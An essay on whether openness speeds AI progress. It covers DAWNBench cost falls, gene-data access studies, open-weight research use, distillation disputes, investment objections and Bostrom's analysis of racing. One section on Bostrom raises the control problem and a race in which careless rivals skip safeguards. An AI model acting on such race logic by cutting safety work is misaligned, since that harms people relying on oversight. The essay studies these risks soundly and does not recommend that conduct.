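Some of the fall in time and cost has little to do with openness. The later teams used newer chips, cloud companies cut their prices, and Google's April entry ran on hardware that the public couldn't get. Petrik also notes that other groups had already trained comparable models in 15 to 20 minutes on larger clusters, though at least some of those models were somewhat less accurate. So some of the apparent progress on the leaderboard came from entries that used methods already known elsewhere.

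Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, put the fall in cost at 184-fold, from $2,323 to the $12.60 that Google's cheapest run cost in September 2018. (Measured from the $1,112.64 that Petrik reports, the fall is about 88-fold.) They also counted the arithmetic operations needed to train to this accuracy, which separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better or cheaper hardware. That number had fallen about tenfold, at a pace similar to the doubling of efficiency every 16 months that they found for an easier target. At that pace a tenfold gain takes more than four years, and the contest had been running for about one. Algorithms that need fewer operations therefore probably explain only a small part of the contest's fall in cost, and newer chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip explain most of it.

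Sharing can help with the last of these, because how much work a chip can do depends largely on software. Google ran the same model on the same hardware with two successive versions of TensorFlow, its open source software for building neural networks. The older version took 12 hours 26 minutes and the newer one 8 hours 53 minutes. Every other TensorFlow user could get the same improvement by installing the update.

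Over a longer period, published designs clearly did matter. Hernandez and Brown measured progress against AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition started the deep-learning boom. By 2019, researchers could match it with 44 times fewer operations, or 30 times fewer if AlexNet's creators had stopped training once it had nearly finished improving. Hardware improving at the traditional rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. The gain came through a series of designs published by different groups. GoogLeNet cut the requirement by a factor of 4.3, MobileNet by 11, ShuffleNet by 21 and later 25, and EfficientNet by 44. Hernandez and Brown could make the comparison with modest resources because others had already posted working versions of most of these networks.

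The contest also shows how sharing helps people check results. The organisers hadn't required anyone to publish code, but every ImageNet entrant did. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) describes how the organisers could therefore rerun the top single-machine entries several times to see whether a lucky run had won. The results were fairly stable. The organisers also tested the models on about 2,800 new photographs from Flickr, in case the teams had tuned their models to the original test, and the models did about as well as a standard ResNet. They also found that even the good entries used as little as a tenth of what their GPUs could do, so the next competitors could see where to look for gains.

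It's impossible to say how much slower progress would have been if the ImageNet teams had kept their code secret, because there is no such contest to compare against.

This makes it risky to project the ImageNet figures onto language models. Recht does so when discussing a proposal for a fully open American rival to DeepSeek. He takes $6 million as the cost of training DeepSeek's model and observes that a 500-fold improvement, like the one in DAWNBench, would bring it under $20,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. But the DAWNBench improvement was in training time, and a university has to pay for every machine it uses. The cost of ImageNet training had fallen only 23-fold by April 2018, which would turn $6 million into about $260,000. Even the 150-fold fall by 2020 would leave it at $40,000. Stanford's starting entry may also have been easier to improve on than a model whose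 developers already had strong reasons to save money. *Public Intelligence*, Recht's later call on argmin for open models, data and code, describes efficiency gains from openness as "guaranteed". The ImageNet record is a good reason to expect some gains, but it doesn't guarantee their size.

### The transformer and the software that closed laboratories use

The best-known open result in AI is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. When a transformer processes a word, it calculates how relevant each of the other words in view is and draws on the relevant ones. It can do this for all the words of a training text at once. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, so the transformer made much better use of large numbers of chips.

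Google paid the researchers who designed the transformer. OpenAI then used the design for its GPT models (the T stands for "transformer"), and Google's other main competitors used it for theirs. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit from one developer's work that others get without paying for it.

In July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* used this history to argue against the restrictions. It pointed out that closed laboratories depend on open work beyond the transformer. They use open source software to run their computers, train and test their models, and serve the finished models to customers. Meta created and gave away PyTorch, one of the most widely used programs for building neural networks.

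Today's models rest on published research, which is strong evidence that closed laboratories didn't build everything themselves. It is weaker evidence that future models will need more published research, because the leading laboratories have kept improving their models since they stopped publishing most of their methods. The software argument is more secure because laboratories still depend on shared tools. If those tools stopped improving, each laboratory would have to maintain its own.

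The Open Source Initiative also cites an estimate that open source software has a "demand-side value" of $8.8 trillion. This is roughly what companies would have to spend to replace the open source software they use if it didn't exist. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and 1,000 companies use it. Its demand-side value would be $1 billion, the total they would spend if each had to write its own version. In practice many would buy a commercial substitute or share the cost, so the real saving would be smaller.

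Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure the value of existing software, not how fast anything improves. A company that saves money on software might spend it on research or pay it to shareholders. The estimate also covers open source software in general, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

### What happens when people restrict access

Economists have studied the effect of access on research more rigorously, mainly in biology, where they can compare materials that scientists could use freely with similar ones that they couldn't.

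The sequencing of the human genome was an unusually good test of how openness affects research. A public project began sequencing human genes in 1990 and, from 1996, posted its data within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started later and published a draft in 2001. It let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but it banned redistribution and required anyone who wanted to make a product to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The restrictions lasted at most two years, because the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003 and put the sequences in the public domain.

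Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, tracked the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

That comparison could mislead, because the public project chose to start with some genes of known medical importance, so Celera's may have been less interesting. When Williams controlled for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that the number of papers about them rose in the first year after the genes became public and stayed at the higher level.

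Williams also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it would fall into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but scientists' knowledge of how the later-released genes affect health was still about a year behind in 2009, when the data ended. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

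Williams also summarises Fiona Murray and colleagues' study of research on genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain types and later gave scientists freer access to them. Murray and colleagues matched papers about those mice with papers about mice that the change didn't affect. Once the restrictions ended, citations to the papers on DuPont's mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others. The researchers also found evidence that the restrictions had made experiments less varied, which matters because unusual experiments sometimes open new lines of research.

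Patents give a different result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. They linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and investment. They then compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, because patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck.

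The difference may be because a patent application has to describe the invention publicly, and scientists can often use a patented gene in research without the owner noticing or objecting, whereas Celera's customers had to accept a contract before they could see the data. If this explanation is right, controlling access to something slows research more than holding a legal claim over it.

### What carries over to AI

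The biological studies are most relevant to datasets and model weights, which, like gene data and engineered mice, are expensive materials that others can build on. AI developers also rely more on secrecy than on patents, so Celera is probably a better comparison than the patent study. Celera's terms were milder than those of a closed AI laboratory, because academics could see all of Celera's data for free, while outsiders normally cannot inspect a closed laboratory's weights at any price.

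The effect may be smaller in AI, though. A scientist who wants to know what one gene does has to study that gene, but a researcher who wants to know how language models handle negation can use any available model. The effect of closing one model depends on how good the remaining open models are. It would be small for questions that researchers can answer by studying any decent model, and large for questions about the most capable models.

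The studies also compare research on some materials with research on others. If Celera's terms pushed a biologist from one gene to another, the gap in research between the two genes grew, but total research didn't shrink by as much.

A harder problem is that these studies measure the effects of openness only after the material exists. Williams notes that the public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date up to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers think the competition was the cause. Celera's restrictions may have held back research on its genes, while the hope of profiting from such restrictions may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. Similarly, a company that had to publish its weights might decide not to train the model. Williams mentions that a government or another body could preserve the incentive and still get open access by paying the owner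 to put the material in the public domain. For AI, that could mean buying the rights to a finished model, or paying for an open one from the start, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

The effects in biology were also modest compared with advocates' stories. A loss of 20% to 30% on the affected genes is large enough to matter to patients, but it is far smaller than a 500-fold speed-up. Small differences can add up if each advance depends on the one before, as Donoho's account of the research cycle would predict, but the biological studies don't follow a chain of discoveries long enough to test that.

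### What open weights add

Nearly all the evidence discussed so far concerns open research, meaning papers, code, data and shared tests. Current policy disputes are mostly about open weights, where there is less evidence and it is of a different kind.

Researchers can do more with a model when they have its weights. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* examined more than 250 papers whose methods required access to a model's weights, and sorted the research into seven types of use. Some researchers trained a model further on new data to see how its behaviour changed, and others studied its internal workings to learn how it processes information. In a sample of papers that used closed models, CSET found that researchers did almost nothing except send the model text and study its replies. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic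 research", including his own.

Access to a model's weights also makes some conclusions more reliable. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that experiments often rest on assumptions about the model that researchers can check only with information currently available for open-weight models. For example, a psychologist who repeats last year's experiment on a closed model and gets a different answer can't tell whether the first study was mistaken or the model has changed. A saved copy of the weights would let the psychologist rerun the experiment on the same model.

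Researchers use open-weight models heavily. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of about 21 million scientific articles for language models used as instruments or objects of study, excluding those used only for help with writing. In the first half of 2026, 16,125 papers relied on a single model family, and 44% of them used an open-weight one. People sometimes misquote that figure as a share of all AI research. Another 29,000 papers used several families, usually to compare them, and 87% of those included at least one open-weight family. Across both groups, about 72% of papers used open weights.

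Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen alone rose to 22%. Dunivin, with good reason, doesn't read this as a turn toward openness. After adjusting for date and field, he estimates that papers with authors at Chinese institutions had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% for papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from elsewhere, the figures were 15% and 18.5%. If the Chinese institutions had been choosing openness for its own sake, they should have favoured those other open models too. Price, performance in Chinese and ease of access may all matter more, although Dunivin couldn't separate these motives.

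These figures measure use and don't show that research went faster. Some of the scientists who chose Qwen would have done much the same study with a closed model, but others, such as those who wanted to examine the model's internals, needed an open one.

Open weights alone provide only part of what Donoho describes. Anyone can rerun the finished model, fine-tune it, score the new version on a public benchmark and post it for others to improve. This cycle works well for adapting models and making them cheaper to run, but badly for finding better ways to train a model from scratch, because outsiders can't repeat the original training without the code and data. Recht prefers open weights to closed ones but says researchers "shouldn't have to settle" for them, and he is dismayed that so many write papers about systems whose training data they have never seen.

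Recht also blames some of the shortage of open data on well-meaning researchers concerned about fairness and privacy. They have found harmful or sensitive material in public datasets, and the owners have then withdrawn or altered them. Recht thinks this mainly hurts universities, since companies go on training on similar material in private. That harm is real, but people whose private pictures or records turn up in a public dataset have reason to want it withdrawn even if companies keep using similar material.

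Open research does not always depend on open weights. The ImageNet teams shared training code and a common dataset, but their task was to train a model from scratch, so finished weights would have been no use to them. The transformer spread through a paper. When the Open Source Initiative cites such history to defend access to Chinese open-weight models, it uses evidence about open research to support open weights. A government could restrict the weights of powerful models and still let researchers publish papers, software and datasets. That would preserve most of what made the ImageNet contest work, but it would also end many of the experiments that CSET catalogued, at least on the restricted models.

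## Two objections to the argument from progress

The argument from progress assumes that openness makes AI advance faster and that faster progress is good. Critics have attacked both premises. Some point out that somebody has to pay for the next model before anyone can share it, and that openness may weaken the reason to pay. Others accept that openness speeds AI up but see this as a drawback, because they think AI is already advancing faster than people can learn to control it.

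### Paying for the next model

A developer spends an enormous sum training a model before it earns anything, and can charge the most for it while it is better than what rivals offer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a June 2026 essay excerpted in Willison (2026) that developers recover a significant fraction of the training cost in the few months after release, before competition grows and margins shrink.

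A simple formula shows how openness can both help and hurt such a developer:

profit = rL − (1 − s)C

Here *r* is the monthly margin while the model is ahead (what customers pay, minus the cost of serving them), and *L* is the number of months it stays ahead. *C* is what the model would cost to develop without outside help, and *s* is the share of that cost that other people's published work saves. A company that cares only about money will train the model if it expects the result to be positive.

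Publishing weights mainly reduces *L*, because once anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, customers can run it themselves or buy it from the cheapest host. Publishing research mainly raises *s*, though it also helps rivals catch up. The figures below are invented, with *C* at $1,000 million and *r* at $150 million.

| Invented case | Lead (L) | Cost saved (s) | Income | Cost | Profit |
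|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals publish almost nothing | 8 months | 10% | $1,200m | $900m | $300m |
| Rivals publish weights but little research | 4 months | 20% | $600m | $800m | −$200m |
| Rivals publish research but no weights | 7 months | 40% | $1,050m | $600m | $450m |

In the second case the company would do better not to train the model. In the third it earns more than it would if everyone kept their work secret. Openness raises profit whenever the saving exceeds the profit lost from a shorter lead. With these numbers, each extra ten percentage points of *s* saves $100 million, enough to offset losing 20 days of lead.

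The formula leaves out several factors that weaken the objection. Margins don't drop to zero the day an open model catches up, because a large open model is expensive to run and some customers will pay for convenience. A closed rival can also end the lead first, and if it does so after two months, an open model that arrives after four does less damage. A company with a short lead may also respond by training new models more often rather than giving up.

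Companies also have reasons to invest in research even when others can use the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A firm that does original research gets better at using other people's research. Copying takes time, so even an open developer has a head start. The best young researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them can hire them more easily. Some firms also own or sell something that becomes more valuable when the new idea spreads. For example, a software company may give away a program and sell support for it.

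Bostrom distinguishes a rule that pushes every developer towards openness from one developer's decision to be more open. A general rule could reduce investment across the industry, and he finds its overall effect on progress ambiguous. A single developer who gives work away probably speeds progress, especially if the work is theoretical and doesn't compete with anyone's product. But he cites an economic model in which, under some assumptions, donated research drives out more private research than it replaces.

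In the formula, *s* depends on what other developers publish, while a developer's own releases mostly shorten its lead. Each developer would therefore prefer to stay closed while the others are open. If they all stay closed, they may all end up in the first row of the table when the third would have suited them better.

Slower progress also has to be weighed against wider use. Bostrom points out that openness lets people use existing technology for little more than it costs to run. If openness slowed progress only slightly, society could still benefit overall. A large slowdown would probably outweigh the benefits of wider use, especially over a long period.

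### Distillation

A developer can lose its lead without publishing anything. A rival can distil a closed model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival then gets some of the benefit of the original training for the price of the queries. In the formula, the rival's *s* goes up and the original developer's *L* goes down.

American officials have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to theft. Anthropic said that three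 Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is not much for a busy programmer and would make a single account hard to spot. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the total is good evidence of an organised effort. It doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models, which also depend on their developers' own research and computing power.

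In the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026), the signatories describe distillation as a normal way to improve and test models, and warn policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods of developing models with misappropriation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls this the only surprising part of the letter. He counts 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic didn't sign, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

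These positions are closer than they look, since a person can approve of distillation and still object to fake accounts. Stout focuses on the fraud, arguing that the alleged copying was a failure of Anthropic's API security and had nothing to do with open weights. The company that runs an API can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can. If the government restricted open models instead, it would protect closed developers from the results of their own weak security.

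Stout is right that banning open weights wouldn't stop anyone from querying a closed model. But the investment problem would remain even without fraud, because a rival that used its real name and paid full price for every answer would shorten the developer's lead just as much. Open weights can increase the loss, because a rival that distils a model and publishes the result gives it to everyone else too.

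A laboratory that relies on distillation can spread abilities cheaply, but another developer has to create them first. If closed developers spent less on frontier models, the laboratory would have less to copy. The more the best open-weight models rely on distillation, the weaker they are as evidence that open development could replace closed investment.

### Do open weights slow AI down?

Ball put the investment objection most bluntly on X on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that in the end they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending on things like data centres). He reasoned that if a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors will stop paying for expensive ones and eventually only governments will, an outcome he called "full AI communism", as quoted by Stout.

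*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball, when challenged, distinguished between how quickly capable AI reaches people and how fast the frontier advances. He thought open models did about as well as closed ones on the first but slowed the second considerably. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI to solve real problems is also a form of acceleration. Ball conceded the point for the short term but not for the long term.

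Ball works for a company that competes with open models. That is a reason to check his argument, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on where he works.

Stout's main reply is that a cheap, widely available product does not necessarily end investment. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet it became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products they built on it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's view, because free substitutes are a threat only if customers don't value frontier abilities enough to pay for them, in which case those abilities weren't worth their price.

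This second reply overlooks timing. Customers may value a new ability highly and still switch to a free copy when one appears four months later, before the company that developed it has recovered its costs. The Linux example is more persuasive, but Linux grew through many small contributions, while a frontier model needs one very large payment before anyone knows how well it will turn out.

Revenue growth so far counts against the strong form of Ball's claim. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Open models improved a great deal over the same period. Todd thinks that competition from them keeps prices down, but revenue still rose fast enough to pay for more computing power. But revenue isn't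 profit, and Ball's prediction is about the long run, so a few years of growth can't refute it.

### What the bond market suggests

Financial markets offer a more indirect test. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied US government bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. These yields are the interest rates at which the government can borrow. In theory, long-term rates should rise if people expect to become much richer or expect everyone to die, since in either case they have less reason to save.

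An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields fell around releases of mostly closed models. Björkegren found the same for closed models and the opposite for open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, the yield on 30-year bonds changed as follows, relative to its trend:

| Type of release | Change in 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| Closed | Fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points |
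| Open-weight | Rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points |

The gap between the two is statistically stronger than the rise after open releases, which in some tests is hard to tell from chance. The gap also isn't explained by how good the models were, how far they trailed the frontier, or whether the open ones came from China.

If investors shared Ball's view, they should have expected open releases to reduce spending on data centres. Less demand for borrowing would tend to push yields down, but yields rose. One explanation Björkegren considers, almost the reverse of Ball's, is that open models may let many more kinds of firms invest, for instance in training their own versions or building private computing clusters.

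But the rise could have other causes. Investors may have expected faster growth or a higher risk of catastrophe. Inflation-protected bonds moved less, so some of the change probably reflected expected inflation. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. There was also weak evidence that shares in big American technology companies did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, which would fit Ball's view that open models reduce profits. The study did not measure investment in AI itself, so it is at most slight evidence against him.

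### Rapid progress behind closed doors

The recent history of AI more directly challenges the claim that progress needs openness. The frontier has advanced very quickly since 2024, mostly inside companies that publish little about their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a sudden jump in performance and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI launched the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing its method, four months before DeepSeek released its open-weight R1.

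The most detailed evidence comes from an 11-week investigation in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings.

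METR's rough estimate, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, is that 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The overall speed-up was much smaller, perhaps partly because people are poor judges of their own productivity and because a faster programmer may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

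So a closed laboratory can make very fast progress, but we can't infer from this whether it would have made more or less in a more open industry. Anthropic kept most of its methods private both before and after October 2025, so the change in its speed can't be due to a change in its openness. METR also studied only one company, which could build on the transformer, shared software and other laboratories' published research. In the formula's terms, a closed company in a partly open industry can have both a long lead and a large saving, but it would lose much of the saving if all the other companies were closed too.

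Anthropic's behaviour supports the view that sharing speeds up others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. McCandlish therefore accepts the first premise of the argument from progress, at least for these details, and rejects the second.

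### Bostrom on racing and caution

Bostrom gave the second premise its most careful examination. He thinks faster AI development is probably good in the short and medium term, because better medicine, transport and science should outweigh the harm from particular uses. He has doubts about the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Humanity would then face what he calls the control problem, which is how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control them to use them for the common good.

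Faster progress would leave less time to solve either problem. But Bostrom gives this limited weight because he expects a little more openness to change the speed of AI progress only modestly. He worries more that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the lead when the race ends. He wrote before the dispute about downloadable language models, but his argument applies at least as strongly to weights, since anyone who downloads them also gets the results of the computing power and data used in training.

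The lead that lets a company earn back its costs also gives it time to be careful, and in a close race that lead is small. Bostrom imagines that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with an eight-month lead can do the work and still be ahead, but one with a four-month lead falls two months behind, and a less careful rival may take over. The same thing happens if safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

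The number of rivals also matters. If each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten. The 10% is invented, but the overall chance rises with the number of rivals for any figure between 0% and 100%. Having more rivals also makes agreement among them harder.

This argument assumes that rivals can overtake the leader as well as follow it. Someone who downloads a four-month-old model has a much better starting point than before, but still needs vast computing power to improve on it. A laboratory can't surpass another's model through distillation alone. Most people who download weights therefore never join the race that Bostrom describes, although a few well-funded companies and governments could. AI that speeds up research makes this more of a concern, since a strong open model could help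 those who download it develop the next one.

Openness can also improve safety by letting outside experts study a system. Bostrom thinks they may help more with safety than with performance. A developer soon finds out if a model performs badly, but can believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe. Outsiders may also care more about safety than employees who profit from a successful product.

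Bostrom doesn't give one verdict on openness as a whole:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it gives away little else | Others can use and improve them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
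| Science and source code | Better early than late | Spreads useful technology, but narrows leads |

A company could share everything in the first three rows without publishing any weights, or publish its weights without disclosing its goals, its forecasts or the dangers it had found. Someone who accepts Bostrom's analysis therefore has little reason to judge a developer mainly by whether people can download its models.

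### Who gets the benefits, and when

Bostrom expects openness to reduce the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. If many developers have similar technology, none can easily dictate terms to the rest. A firm promise to share could also make the race to develop AI less intense, since people who expect to benefit whoever wins have less reason to cut corners.

The promise works only if people believe it. Bostrom considers a developer that shares its work while AI is weak and stops when AI becomes dangerous. This would bring the early benefits and avoid the later risks, but others would know that the developer could stop, so its openness wouldn't reassure them. For example, Björkegren recalls that OpenAI began in 2015 by encouraging its researchers to publish and promising to share its patents, and later closed its most capable models, citing their potential for harm.

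Bostrom also sees risks in spreading power. Agreeing on limits may be harder when many independent groups control advanced AI, and one reckless group could do great damage if attack turns out to be easier than defence. He doubts that having many AI systems would keep each of them in check. If developers all build on the same open code, their systems may share a flaw and fail in the same way.

His overall judgement depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people alive today die each year. If advanced AI could greatly extend life, every year of delay would deprive some of them of that chance. Someone who cares mainly about people now living therefore has a strong reason to want AI sooner, and may want openness if it helps. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations has less reason to hurry, because most of those people will benefit whether AI arrives in one decade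 or the next, but would never exist if it caused human extinction.

The extinction risk worth accepting for faster progress depends heavily on whether future people count. As a rough calculation, assume that advanced AI would stop people from dying and that openness brings it forward by a year. This would save about 1% of people now alive. If only these people count, it is worth accepting up to about one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If there will also be 100 future people for every person now alive, and they count equally, the acceptable increase falls to about 0.01 percentage points. The first two assumptions favor speed, and Bostrom would expect a small increase in openness to gain much less than a year. Even someone who cares only about the living would need to weigh that gain against the added danger of a closer race, which threatens them too.

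### Proposals to slow the frontier

By 2026 many people inside the leading companies doubted that faster progress was better. On 28 July they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison reported in early August had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They didn't ask for an immediate pause, but they wanted to be able to slow down, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

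Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still opposed a general pause but outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

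A company that waited that long on its own could use up nearly all of its lead over open models, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. It would have more room if its unreleased models were further ahead. A law that bound every American laboratory would remove the pressure from domestic rivals but not from Chinese ones. Pacing is therefore easier if fewer developers are close to the frontier, and published weights tend to bring more of them close. Computing power still limits how many developers can take advantage of those weights, which gives governments a way to control the pace without restricting weights.

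### Openness when speed is unwanted

Someone who supports openness only because it speeds up AI has to oppose it if they decide that AI should slow down. Evidence that sharing code made ImageNet training much faster, and would do the same for frontier models, would then give them more reason to oppose openness.

If Ball is right that open weights discourage investment at the frontier, people who want the frontier to slow down likewise have a reason to favor them. That wouldn't show that open weights make AI safer, because a slow race can still be close, and Bostrom worries mainly about narrow leads. But these people couldn't consistently object to open weights both for speeding up the frontier and for slowing it down.

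People can also want speed in some areas and not in others. A person might want hospitals to adopt today's models quickly, safety researchers to share everything they learn, and laboratories to take longer to develop the next generation. That person could consistently favour publishing older models and safety methods while keeping the newest weights private, but they would be supporting openness only where it speeds up something they want to happen faster.

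Supporters of openness at the frontier need a reason other than speed to defend it during a slowdown. People who value openness as an end already have one, while those who value it as a means can appeal to outside scrutiny of safety, or to Bostrom's hope that openness will keep a small group from taking most of the benefits. That hope depends on whether open models weaken the largest companies or leave them in control of the chips, data centres and customers that everyone else needs.

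## Open models, prices and concentration

Open weights weaken a large AI company most directly by limiting what it can charge. Whether they also reduce its power depends on what else it owns, because customers still need chips to run a model and software to make it useful.

### How open weights lower prices

Only the developer and its licensed partners can sell access to a closed model, but any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight one. These companies, known as hosts, pay for computers, electricity and engineers but not for training the model.

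Suppose a host rents a server for $40 an hour and uses it to process 100 million tokens an hour. (Tokens are the word fragments by which companies measure and charge for AI use.) Running the model then costs the host 40 cents per million tokens. If it charges $2, a rival with the same kind of server can charge $1 and still make money, and another can charge 60 cents. The price stops falling near 40 cents, because hosts lose money below that. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* credits this kind of competition for much of the popularity of Chinese models.

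Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. That summer, the usage-weighted average price per million input tokens was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

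Having more sellers doesn't make a model cheaper if one company sets the price. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. Model size must explain some of the rest, since a large model costs more to run however many companies host it.

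Customers can also change hosts without changing models. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests among a model's hosts according to price. But some hosts compress the weights to save memory, which can make the answers worse, and some are slow or often fail. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts of the same models and found that the more expensive ones were consistently faster, but price did not predict the quality of the answers. A careful customer has to test each host, and keep testing, because quality changes over time.

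A customer can also run the model without a host. This makes sense mainly for heavy, steady users, because an idle server costs as much as a busy one. If the server in the example ran at a quarter of its capacity, each million tokens would cost $1.60 instead of 40 cents. Large hosts have an advantage over small ones for the same reason, since they can keep their servers busy by combining many customers.

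A new firm can build a product on an open model without paying to train its own. The Manhattan Institute reports that developers have posted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and that American start-ups increasingly build on Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Most of these derivatives are probably small experiments, as most open source projects are, but a firm needs only one good model to build its product on.

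### What comparable models cost

In August 2026, by Mozilla's comparison of list prices, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 cost 30% as much per token as Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference in cost for a given task could be larger or smaller, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach the same answer.

Mozilla also puts the best open model's price at 60% of the closed leader's. If Mozilla measured price the same way both times, the leader cost about half as much as Fable 5, so a customer could save a lot by switching from one closed model to another.

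### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Mozilla's most quoted finding is about revenue. As its technology chief, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, puts it, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Those shares imply a large difference in earnings per unit of work:

- Open models: 4% of revenue ÷ 33.3% of work = 0.12
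- Closed models: 96% of revenue ÷ 66.7% of work = 1.44
- Ratio: 1.44 ÷ 0.12 = 12

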